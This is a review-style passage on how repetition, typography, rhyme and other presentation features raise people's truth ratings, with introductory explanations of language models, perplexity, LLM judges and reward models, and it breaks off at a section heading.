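# Fluency and presentation effects on truth judgments by people, language models and reward models

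## Basic terms: processing fluency, language models and reward models

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information, and how easy it feels. Psychologists study it partly because people tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easy to read, or when they have seen or heard it before (the illusory truth effect), although neither bears on whether the statement is true. Developers now often use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to rate claims and compare answers. A related kind of program, the reward model, produces scores that developers use in training.

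A camel's hump stores fat, but *Judging Truth* (Brashier and Marsh, 2020) lists the claim that it stores water among the things that most people believe. Suppose one person reads this claim once, in a web article, and another reads it five times, because five websites copied that article. The second person has learned no more about camels than the first. Someone could recreate this situation for a language model by pasting either one or five copies of the article into its input and asking whether the claim is true.

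Suppose somebody asks what a camel keeps in its hump. One answer is the plain sentence "The hump holds water, which the camel uses up in the desert." Another opens with "Definitely water" in bold type, then lists the hump's contents and their use in two bullet points. Both answers make the same false claims. They differ only in presentation features, which are properties of a text that can change while its factual content stays the same.

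A person may well believe a claim more after reading it five times, or trust an answer more when it is in bullet points than in plain text. To study whether language models and reward models make the same mistakes, we need to know what ease of processing means in a person and what a model computes when it produces a judgment.

### Ease of processing and truth ratings

Almost anything that makes mental work easier or harder can change processing fluency. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, sorts the causes roughly by the stage of processing they affect. Strong contrast between print and background, a legible font or handwriting, a familiar accent, and a longer time on the screen help a person make out the physical form of a stimulus quickly. Psychologists call this ease perceptual fluency. Simple wording, a context that fits the message, and background knowledge help a person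 understand the meaning quickly, and psychologists usually call this ease conceptual fluency.

Someone who has recently encountered a sentence recognizes its words faster the next time and understands it with less effort. Words that are hard to pronounce also reduce fluency, and according to Schwarz, tensing the muscle that draws the eyebrows together makes a task feel harder.

These causes all produce much the same feeling. A text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is poor or the argument is incoherent. Schwarz reports that people are very sensitive to the ease or difficulty but insensitive to its source. What they conclude from it depends on the question they are answering. When judging whether they have seen a word before, they take ease as a sign that they have. When judging how long the word stayed on the screen, they take the same ease as a sign that it stayed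 there a long time. When judging whether a claim is true, they count ease in its favour.

A change in how easy something is to process matters more than how easy it is. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a paper on aesthetic judgment, separates absolute fluency, which is objectively fast and easy processing, from relative fluency, which is processing that is faster or easier than some comparison. For example, a clearly printed sentence stands out among faint ones but not among other clearly printed ones.

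A truth rating is a judgment of how true a statement is, made either on a scale or as a choice between true and false. Brashier and Marsh use a six-point scale in their own experiments, which has no middle option, so people with no idea must still lean one way or the other. Brashier and Marsh also restrict the term to judgments about objective truth, as opposed to attitudes. This distinction matters because repeated contact can also make people like a thing more, but liking is measured separately, and a person can dislike a claim and still rate it as true.

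Ease can affect such a rating through the criteria people use to assess a claim. Schwarz names five: whether the claim fits with what else they know, whether it is consistent and plausible in itself, what evidence supports it, whether other people accept it, and whether its source is credible. A person can check each one slowly, by going through the details, or quickly, by noticing how easy the claim is to process. For example, to judge whether others accept a claim, a person can recall who has actually said it or just notice that it sounds familiar. Easy processing favours acceptance on all five criteria, so a person who checks them all quickly gets five apparent reasons to believe the claim from a single feeling. Relying on that feeling may not always be a mistake, since claims that are easy to process may also be true more often.

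### How a language model assigns probabilities to tokens

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a token as a word or part of a word. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but in one of the book's examples a 12-word German title becomes 27 tokens.

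Their worked example starts with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. After "all" is added, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17 and everything else very little. The probability of getting "all the" after the opening words is the product of the two probabilities, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

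The same calculation works on a text that somebody else wrote. Instead of picking tokens, the program records the probability that the model assigns to each token of the text in turn. Researchers can use these probabilities to measure how predictable a sentence is for a particular model without asking the model anything.

The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, called pretraining, developers run the model over billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model learns many facts this way, because predicting the end of "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic, but it is trained to predict the next token even when the sentence is false.

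A language model produces a truth rating by the same process. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the claim and asks for a number or for "true" or "false", and the model assigns probabilities to the possible replies. The researcher can record the reply that the model generates or, if the developer gives access to them, the probabilities. The probabilities are more informative because they can reveal a shift, such as from 0.55 to 0.80 on "true", that leaves the reply unchanged. This process need not involve a feeling of ease. Jurafsky and Martin warn that words such as "understand" and "intend" imply something incorrect about the kind of agency a language model has. The same caution applies to "believe", so a model's "truth rating" here means only its output.

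### Perplexity

Researchers usually sum up the predictability of a whole text in one number, its perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of technical documentation, gives the standard definition. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ ln p )

where p is the probability that the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms over all t tokens. In words: take the logarithm of each probability, average them, change the sign and undo the logarithm.

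Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, and their average is −1.04. Changing the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of about 2.8. Roughly, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The perplexity would be exactly 4 if every token had a probability of 0.25. Perplexity is lower when the text is more predictable to the model, and it reaches its minimum of 1 when every token has a probability of 1.

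The averaging keeps long texts from looking improbable merely because they are long. The four tokens above have a joint probability of 1 in 64. An eight-token text with the same pattern has a joint probability of 1 in 4,096, but both texts have a perplexity of 2.8.

Each p in the formula depends on the tokens before it, so a sentence's perplexity can change with context, even for one model. The camel claim can have one perplexity at the start of a prompt and another after an article that already contains it. The formula also has no term for truth, so a false sentence that follows a common pattern may have a lower perplexity than a true sentence in unusual words.

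That makes perplexity an obvious candidate for the machine counterpart of processing fluency, although perplexity is a property of a text under a model and processing fluency is something a person experiences. "Fluent" also has a different meaning in machine translation, where it describes output that reads as well-formed English, so a paper on fluency in language models may have nothing to do with ease of processing.

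### What an LLM judge does

Many tasks, such as translation and conversation, have no single correct answer against which to check a model's output. People can rate the output, but human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and developers need a lot of them. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it has become more common to have another language model do the rating. An LLM (large language model) judge is a language model used to score or compare answers. It may score one answer at a time or pick the better of two answers to the same question.

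A language model becomes a judge mostly through its prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Under this prompt, the model must compare two assistants' answers impartially, considering their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must then give a short explanation, followed by a verdict in a fixed format, with one letter for each assistant and a third for a tie. Accuracy is one of six factors, so a judge that follows the prompt could prefer a detailed wrong answer to a correct one with little detail.

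The prompt also contains instructions to ignore the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants, evidently because its writers expected these features to bias the verdict. Developers have to test whether such instructions are enough, and Jurafsky and Martin note that they often compare a judge's verdicts with those of human experts on a small sample.

### What a reward model does

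A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) say this number in effect represents how preferable the answer is. According to Lambert, people usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to the end of a language model. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of internal values, and the added layer converts that list into the score.

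*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses "preference models" to cover both reward models and LLM judges. The two differ mainly in their inputs and outputs. The paper's reward model takes a question and one answer and produces a score, while its judge takes a question and two answers and chooses between them. One can also change a judge's criteria by rewriting its prompt, whereas a reward model's criteria are learned from training data and stored in its weights.

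Each item in that data has a prompt and two answers, with a label showing which answer a person (or sometimes another model) chose. The guidelines for choosing often cover several qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and the label does not record which of them determined the choice. Jurafsky and Martin give an example adapted from the HH-RLHF dataset. The prompt asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, since tomatoes count as fruit. The rejected answer is "Yes." The chosen answer first admits ignorance, then falsely claims that in the US all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies. The choice may have been reasonable given the alternative, but it trains the reward model to give the false answer the higher score.

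To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 is then

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. As Lambert points out, only the difference matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101. A score of 4 is therefore hard to interpret without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

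During training, the reward model scores both answers, and the procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. If the chosen answer leads by 1 point, the penalty is about 0.31. If it trails by 1 point, the penalty is about 1.31. The procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset. The reward model can lower its penalty by using any feature of the text that helps to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, including factual content and bullet points.

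The formula can also express the effect of presentation as a probability. Bharadwaj and colleagues show an answer that lists the same three benefits of exercise in a sentence and in a numbered list. The two versions are roughly a matched pair, meaning two texts with the same content that differ in one presentation feature. Suppose a reward model gave the sentence an invented score of 0.2 and the list 1.2. The formula would then predict that the list wins 73% of the time. If formatting made no difference to the score, the figure would be 50%.

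An outcome reward model estimates the probability that an answer is correct, whereas an ordinary reward model estimates only what people would choose. Outcome reward models, which Lambert describes as relatively niche, learn from answers marked correct or incorrect, typically in mathematics.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers to the same prompt, and a program keeps only the one with the highest score.

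## How repetition raises truth ratings in people

Psychologists first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977, and few doubt that it exists. They still disagree about what causes it and how much it matters when people already know the answer.

### The 1977 experiment

For *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino collected statements about subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, choosing ones that sounded plausible but that most college students were unlikely to know. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) gives two examples: "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because a capybara is a rodent.

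The participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they read 60 statements and rated how certain they were that each one was true or false. Some statements appeared in every session, and the others appeared only once. Ratings of the repeated statements, both true and false, rose over the sessions, while ratings of the others did not change.

Ratings of the statements that appeared only once did not rise, so the students were not simply becoming more generous raters with practice. Learning the facts between sessions cannot alone explain the result either, because it would have lowered their ratings of the false statements.

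Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read some statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of both those statements and new ones, mixed together. The size of the effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Researchers usually repeat different statements for different participants, so that each statement is repeated for some and new for others, because otherwise the repeated statements might happen to be more believable.

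### The size of the effect

Experiments use different rating scales, so to combine their results, researchers divide the difference in ratings by the standard deviation. The result is an effect size, written d or, with a correction for small samples, g. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 points on a six-point scale, an effect size of 0.37 is a rise of about a quarter of a point.

In 2010 Dechêne and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of the effect, covering 51 studies from before 2007. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), they found an effect of d = 0.53 when comparing repeated statements with new ones, and a smaller effect of 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statements at first and second reading.

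Ye and colleagues then did their own meta-analysis of 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They included only comparisons between new statements and statements that people had encountered once before. Small, imprecise studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that studies with disappointing results went unpublished. To correct for this, they fitted a line relating each effect size to its sampling variance and used it to estimate the effect in a perfectly precise study. The corrected estimate was g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

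That average covers very different experiments. The variance estimates in the paper imply that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average itself. Some of the experiments included conditions in which participants learned that a statement was false. The estimates for several groups of experiments show how much the design matters:

| Group of experiments | Effect size (g) | Number of effect sizes |
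|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements, such as trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines in social media format | 0.17 | 43 |
| Participants only read or listened at first exposure | 0.47 | 73 |
| Participants did an unrelated task at first exposure | 0.42 | 213 |
| Participants rated truth at first exposure | 0.10 | 78 |
| No cue about truth at first exposure | 0.43 | 287 |
| Cue that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |
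| Cue that the statement was true | 0.70 | 33 |

The effect of repetition on truth ratings nearly vanishes when people have to judge truth from the start, and it reverses when something marks the statement as false. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Repetition raised truth ratings more for statements first shown for over five seconds than for those first shown for less time, although this result depended on how the researchers filled in missing data.

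Several other features made no detectable difference. Repetition raised truth ratings about as much for true statements as for false ones, and about as much for spoken statements as for written ones. Paraphrases raised ratings at least as much as exact repeats (g = 0.63 against 0.36), but only 16 of the effect sizes came from paraphrases. Together, the features Ye and colleagues examined explained about 37% of the variation between studies.

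*Nature Communications* published the reviewers' reports on this meta-analysis as a *Peer Review File*. The first version covered 108 studies and did not correct for small-study effects, so the statistical reviewer objected that its estimate was probably inflated. The authors had argued that such corrections would not work with their type of model, but the reviewer disagreed, and the authors added one.

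The same reviewer raised a second concern, which the revision did not fully resolve. Computing an effect size for a within-person design requires the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new statements. Most studies do not report this correlation, so Ye and colleagues filled in 282 of the 366 values from the ones they had. The reviewer warned that this could make the confidence interval too narrow. The estimate only ranges from 0.35 to 0.44 when the lowest and highest plausible correlations are used, so the doubt is more about its precision than about whether the effect exists.

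Other reviewers asked why the first version left out well-known facts and opinions, since Ye and colleagues wanted to draw lessons about misinformation. The revised version includes them. One reviewer complained that the choice of moderators had little to do with theories of the effect. Ye and colleagues accept this in the published paper and say their results cannot decide between the theories. They also concede that their correction is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do. Nearly all the articles came from Europe and North America, so nobody knows how well the figure applies elsewhere.

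### Differences between people

A meta-analysis uses averages, which can hide large differences between participants. Lesche and Stump (2026), in *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, instead collected 808,231 individual ratings from 12,249 people in 59 studies.

In the experiments where people chose between "true" and "false", repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 1.87. If people call a statement true half the time when it is new, they would call it true about 65% of the time when it is repeated. On longer rating scales, repetition raised the average rating by about 8% of the scale.

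Lesche and Stump estimated that the effect of repetition varied most between people, less between experiments and least between statements. For true/false answers, the average effect was 0.63 on the model's logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.67 between people. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, roughly one person in six would call repeated statements true *less* often than new ones.

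In *The truth revisited*, Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020) analysed eight data sets with 1,105 participants. The great majority rated repeated statements as more true, but in five of the data sets a minority reliably rated them as less true. Researchers have tried to predict who is susceptible to the usual effect from traits such as cognitive ability and enjoyment of thinking, with mixed results.

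People also differed more when the test took place on the same day as the exposure. Lesche and Stump suggest that after a few minutes some people still remember where they saw the statement and so discount its familiarity, and that fewer people can do this after a week. They did not control for other differences between the same-day and later experiments, so this is only a possible explanation.

The database contains only studies with public data, so it is not a random sample of the research. Its website, TED, includes an illustrative meta-analysis with an effect size of 0.70, almost double the corrected estimate from Ye and colleagues. The calculation does not correct for small-study effects, and the site carries a warning that the sample is biased. The database is more useful for studying how the effect varies than for estimating its average size.

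### Up to 27 repetitions

Outside the laboratory, people often encounter the same claim many times. To test the effect of this repetition, Hassan and Barber had participants rate how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, some of which appeared many times. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. All the statements were true, so that the experiment would not give participants false beliefs.

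In the first experiment, with 51 participants, the average rating was 3.76 for new statements, 4.27 for statements seen once and 4.69 for statements seen nine times. The second experiment, with 57 participants, went up to 27 exposures:

| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth rating | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The first exposure raised truth ratings by 0.62 points, the next eight by a total of 0.52, and the final eighteen by only 0.09. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each exposure adds less than the one before but the total keeps growing. A logarithm fit individual participants' ratings better than a straight line in both experiments.

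They compared only those two shapes, though, and the average ratings level off faster than a logarithmic curve would. A logarithmic curve drawn through the ratings for zero and one exposure would reach about 6.6 after 27 exposures, above the top of the scale. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures were not statistically significant. The safest reading is that most of the effect comes early, with little further gain after about nine exposures.

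Repetition can also backfire if people notice it and suspect a motive. Hassan and Barber discuss an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who put the claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations into a newspaper interview between one and seven times. More repetition made readers believe the claim more, but it also worked against that effect by making them see the interview as an attempt at persuasion and trust the speaker less.

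Liking also grows with repeated contact (the mere exposure effect), but according to a meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite, it starts to fall after about 62 exposures. Nobody has tested whether truth ratings also fall eventually, and 27 exposures is too few to tell.

### Implausible claims and questions

Early researchers assumed that repetition affected only statements whose truth was uncertain, an assumption that has held up only in part. Because of it, Hasher and colleagues picked facts that students were unlikely to know.

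Findings conflict on whether repetition raises truth ratings for absurd claims. Hassan and Barber cite a 2019 study by Fazio and colleagues in which it did, even for statements like "The earth is a perfect square." But Ye and colleagues list extremely implausible statements among the cases where repetition has not reliably raised ratings. The effect is hard to measure partly because, when nearly everyone rates a claim at the bottom of the scale, a small change in belief may not change their rating.

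Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that repetition raised truth ratings much less when people first saw the content as a question rather than a statement, though a significant effect remained. This pattern appeared in an experiment with 325 people and in another with 235, in which each participant saw both questions and statements. Someone who has read "Is lithium the lightest of all metals?" has already processed nearly all the words of the statement, so familiarity with the words cannot fully explain the effect of repetition.

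### Whether knowledge protects people

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested the old assumption about uncertainty. They used general norms to pick facts that people were likely to know, and afterwards checked what each participant knew. Repetition still raised the truth ratings of false statements that contradicted this knowledge, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard." They used the term *knowledge neglect* for people's failure to use the right answer when they have it stored in memory.

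Political commitment does not seem to protect people from this effect either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found the effect in people whose views the claims contradicted.

Fazio and colleagues also asked whether people use knowledge or fluency first. They compared two models of how a person arrives at an answer. Both use three probabilities: K, that the person retrieves the relevant knowledge; F, that the person relies on fluency and says "true"; and G, that the person guesses "true" when using neither.

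In the knowledge-first model, people rely on fluency only if they fail to retrieve the answer. For a false statement, this gives

P("true") = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

In the fluency-first model, people look for the answer only if fluency has not already settled the matter:

P("true") = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

As an invented example, suppose that K is 0.9, so the person nearly always knows the statement is false, that G is 0.5, and that repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. Both models predict a 5% chance of a "true" answer when the false statement is new. When it is repeated, the chance rises to only 6% if knowledge comes first, but to 24% if fluency comes first.

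The two models' predictions for true statements are algebraically identical. For example, with the same values, both predict a rise from 95% to 96%. Only statements that people firmly know to be false can therefore help in choosing between the models.

Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the original knowledge-first model assumed that people find it as easy to reject a false statement as to confirm a true one. A true statement closely matches what is in memory, but to reject a false one, people have to recall a fact that contradicts it. When Shechter and Klauer allowed for this difference and refitted both models to seven existing data sets, neither fitted clearly better.

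They also doubt that participants in the 2015 study knew the facts as well as it seemed. A false statement counted as known if 60% of people in the norming sample answered correctly. The check of each participant's own knowledge showed the true and false versions together, which makes the right answer easier to spot than when the false version appears alone.

In the first of two new experiments, Shechter and Klauer had 198 people judge the truth of statements that were true, false but plausible, or false and plainly implausible. Repetition had an effect size of 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible false ones and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well. The fluency-first model fitted them badly, even when the researchers allowed fluency to be lower for implausible statements.

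In the second experiment, 126 students in Germany saw a cue before each statement. Before judging "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", a participant might read that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Helpful cues made people much more accurate but did not change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, but this time the data differed significantly from its predictions too. Both models predict that repetition increases belief in false statements at least as much as in true ones, but it increased belief in true statements more.

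This is decent evidence that fluency does not routinely override firm knowledge, although it comes from only two experiments. It does not show that knowledge makes people immune, because even the implausible statements in the first experiment were rated slightly truer after repetition, and people know many things less firmly than they know the shape of the earth.

The two models also imply different kinds of error from repetition. Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, point out that repetition makes people more inclined to say "true" when they lack knowledge in the knowledge-first model, but worse at telling true from false in the fluency-first model. In the invented example, people call known true statements true 90 percentage points more often than known false ones when neither has been repeated. After repetition, the gap is still 90 points in the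 knowledge-first model but falls to 72 in the fluency-first model.

### Rival explanations

The most common explanation is that people mistake the fluency of a repeated statement for a sign of truth. According to Hassan and Barber, people learn to treat fluency as a clue because fluent statements are often true in everyday life. Ye and colleagues cite a supporting experiment in which the effect of repetition reversed when participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood.

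If this explanation is right, repetition should raise a statement's truth rating most when the statement stands out from less fluent ones. Lesche and Stump cite work by Dechêne and colleagues in which the effect reliably appeared only when people judged repeated and new statements together. The meta-analysis could not confirm this because only five of its effect sizes came from experiments in which one group judged only repeated statements and another judged only new ones.

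In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found in three experiments that time pressure did not increase the repetition effect, although they had expected hurried people to rely more on fluency. This counts against the idea that fluency is a shortcut people abandon once they have time to think. They may use it however quickly they judge.

A second explanation is that people may recognize a statement and take that as a reason to believe it. As *The Trajectory of Truth* explains, the impression that a statement has been repeated might then matter more than whether it has. Truth ratings should therefore rise for new statements that people wrongly remember reading, but not for repeated statements that feel new.

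The delay between exposure and test is little help in choosing between recognition and fluency, because both should fade with time. Both accounts also allow for an exception at very short delays, when people may realise why a statement feels familiar. The average effects in the meta-analysis are also little help. They were 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 within a day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week, with no steady decline once the other features of the experiments were held constant.

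The *referential theory*, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017, attributes the effect of repetition to connections in memory between the parts of a statement. For example, "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" refers to capybaras, size and marsupials. Many people have some memory of each, but no strong connection between them. Reading the statement creates or strengthens those connections, so the next time people read it, its parts form a coherent network and it seems truer. Coherent networks are also easier to process, so the theory offers an explanation of where fluency comes from, as well as an alternative to fluency as the cause of higher truth ratings.

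One distinctive prediction of the theory is that a paraphrase should work about as well as an exact repeat, because it connects the same ideas. The meta-analysis supports this. The theory also predicts that a sentence connecting the same ideas in a contradictory way should not help, even if its words are familiar. Absurd claims should gain little, because the new connections conflict with what people already know, and Shechter and Klauer think their first experiment fits this. The theory can also explain why rating truth at first exposure weakens the effect. Someone who decides that a statement is false may store a connection that counts against it. A fluency theorist could reply that judging truth brings relevant knowledge to mind, which makes people rely less on fluency later.

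### Evidence from response times

Response times can help researchers identify the part of a decision that repetition changes, which people's final answers do not show. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) analysed response times with a *diffusion model*, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence moves up and down between a "true" boundary and a "false" boundary, and the person answers when it reaches one.

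Repetition could affect this process in three ways. It could shorten the time people need to take in the sentence, which would make all their answers faster by the same amount. It could move the starting point closer to the "true" boundary, so people need less evidence to say "true" than to say "false". For example, if the starting point is 60% of the way from "false" to "true" and the evidence favours neither, the person will say "true" 60% of the time. Or it could change the *drift rate*, which is the average speed and direction in which the evidence moves.

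In the first experiment, 75 people judged new and repeated statements after ten minutes and after a week. Repetition had all three effects, and each was weaker after a week. Stump and colleagues take the shorter intake time as a sign of perceptual fluency and the faster build-up of evidence as a sign of conceptual fluency.

In this design, people may start weighing a statement before they finish reading it. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore had 81 people read a question and then judge a one-word answer, so that they could time the two steps separately. People read repeated questions faster and were still biased towards "true", but repetition no longer changed the drift rate during judgment. It did change the drift rate when the researchers added reading time to response time, which suggests that people begin gathering evidence as they read.

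These results are hard to explain with a single process. A starting-point bias toward saying "true" held up most clearly under the stricter design, and the knowledge-first model would also predict it for statements that people know nothing about. But fluency, recognition or a more coherent memory could produce this bias. The diffusion model can locate the bias within the decision but cannot identify its source.

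## How typography, rhyme and wording affect people's truth ratings

Repetition is one of many ways to make a statement easier to process. If this ease makes repeated statements seem truer, clear print or a rhyme should also make new statements seem truer. Psychologists have tested this prediction by varying many features, from the colour of the print to the speaker's accent. Many of the early experiments were small, and some of their best-known results did not replicate in larger ones.

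### Colour contrast

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Each statement appeared on a white background in a colour that was either easy to read (red or blue) or harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). Participants called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as if they were guessing, and the easy ones significantly more often.

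The students had not read the statements earlier in the experiment, so repetition cannot explain the result. But the effect was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at d = 0.13, about a third of Ye and colleagues' corrected estimate for repetition.

Later experiments produced very different effect sizes. According to Silva and colleagues, Parks and Toth varied the graphic style of statements in 2006 and found no significant overall effect, only an interaction with an effect size of 0.12. In 2007, Unkelbach found effect sizes from 1.09 to 1.65, which would mean that colour contrast affects truth ratings far more than repetition does. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported 0.51 in 2008.

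Unkelbach trained the participants first, however. They judged easy statements, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each one whether they were right. Unkelbach always showed the true statements in pale print and the false ones in clear print, to reverse the usual link between ease of reading and truth. When participants then judged difficult statements without feedback, they called the pale ones true more often. Effects measured after such training show how readily people learn a rule about print, and probably overstate how much clear print affects their judgments without training.

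In Unkelbach's experiment, participants also applied the new rule to repetition and took novelty as a sign of truth. Silva and colleagues doubted that people treat ease from clear print and ease from repetition as interchangeable. They trained 45 students to connect falsehood with either clear print or repetition, and found that the usual link between repetition and truth was harder to reverse than the link between clear print and truth. In a second experiment, they trained people with colour contrast alone, then varied contrast and repetition together. Unlike in Unkelbach's experiment, participants did not apply the rule they had learned about contrast to repetition.

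According to the contrast effect proposed by Hansen and colleagues, a statement seems truer when clear print comes as a surprise after a run of dim print. The most direct challenge to this comes from *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), which reports two online studies that varied how many dim or clear statements appeared in a row. Neither clear print nor an unexpected switch to it changed truth ratings. Participants did read the clear statements faster, so the print had made reading easier. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

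### Typefaces

The best-known test of typefaces was a quiz that the film-maker Errol Morris posted on the *New York Times* website in 2012, supposedly to find out whether readers were optimists or pessimists. It asked readers whether they agreed with a passage claiming that we live in an era of unprecedented safety. Each reader saw the passage in one of six typefaces, chosen at random. About 45,000 people answered, and agreement was a percentage point or two higher among those who saw it in Baskerville, a traditional book typeface.

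The random assignment was sound, but the result is weak evidence for an effect of fluency. Morris tested only one passage and picked out Baskerville after comparing six typefaces. With about 7,500 readers for each typeface, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.4 percentage points between the highest and lowest results. He also did not measure how easy each typeface was to read, and Baskerville is not obviously easier to read on a screen than Georgia or Helvetica, which he also tested. If the difference was real, readers may have found Baskerville more authoritative.

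### Rhyme and mirrored phrases

*The Keats heuristic* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 1999) used 30 rhyming sayings about human behaviour that nobody in a pilot group of 20 students remembered hearing. The researchers made two non-rhyming versions of each saying by replacing one of the rhyming words with a synonym. "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks" in one version and "What sobriety obscures, alcohol reveals" in the other.

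Sixty other students each read one version of every saying. They used nine-point scales to rate how easy it was to understand and how accurately it described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 for accuracy, against 5.15 and 5.33 for the two sets without rhyme. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether rhyming sayings describe people more accurately than others, and all 60 students said no.

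A gap of over a point on a nine-point scale is large, but it may not all come from rhyme, because some of the altered sayings are also clumsy, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners" and "Fear encourages sharp listening". The pilot group had confirmed that the versions meant the same, but that does not guarantee that they sounded equally natural.

The statistical evidence for the rhyme effect is also weaker than reported. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested whether the advantage of rhyme would hold for other people and for other sayings. They report both results as significant, but the statistic for other sayings was 3.91, below the test's usual cutoff of about 4.01. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* calls the effect about as small as an effect can be and still be reliable, which fairly describes the statistical evidence but not the difference in ratings.

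It is also unclear whether rhymes are convincing because they are easy to process. The students found all three versions about equally easy to understand, with average ratings of 7.06 for the rhymes and 6.83 and 7.11 for the others. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh at first suggested that people treat beauty as a sign of truth, a rule they named after Keats's line "beauty is truth, truth beauty". A year later, in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they argued instead that rhyme makes a saying more fluent and that people mistake this fluency for conviction. The similar ratings do not rule this out, because rhyme might speed up reading without making the meaning feel clearer. The rhyme effect appeared again in the second paper, but it was weaker when the researchers warned participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content.

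Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and Sharpinskyi (2020) tested a related device called antimetabole, in which the second half of a saying repeats words from the first half in reverse order. One example is "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." The plain version was "Success is getting what you wish. Happiness is wanting what you receive." Participants rated the mirrored sayings as significantly more accurate in three of four studies. The differences ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 points, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings. In the fourth study, participants also took about 11% less time to judge the mirrored sayings, which partly explained the higher ratings.

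### Concrete wording

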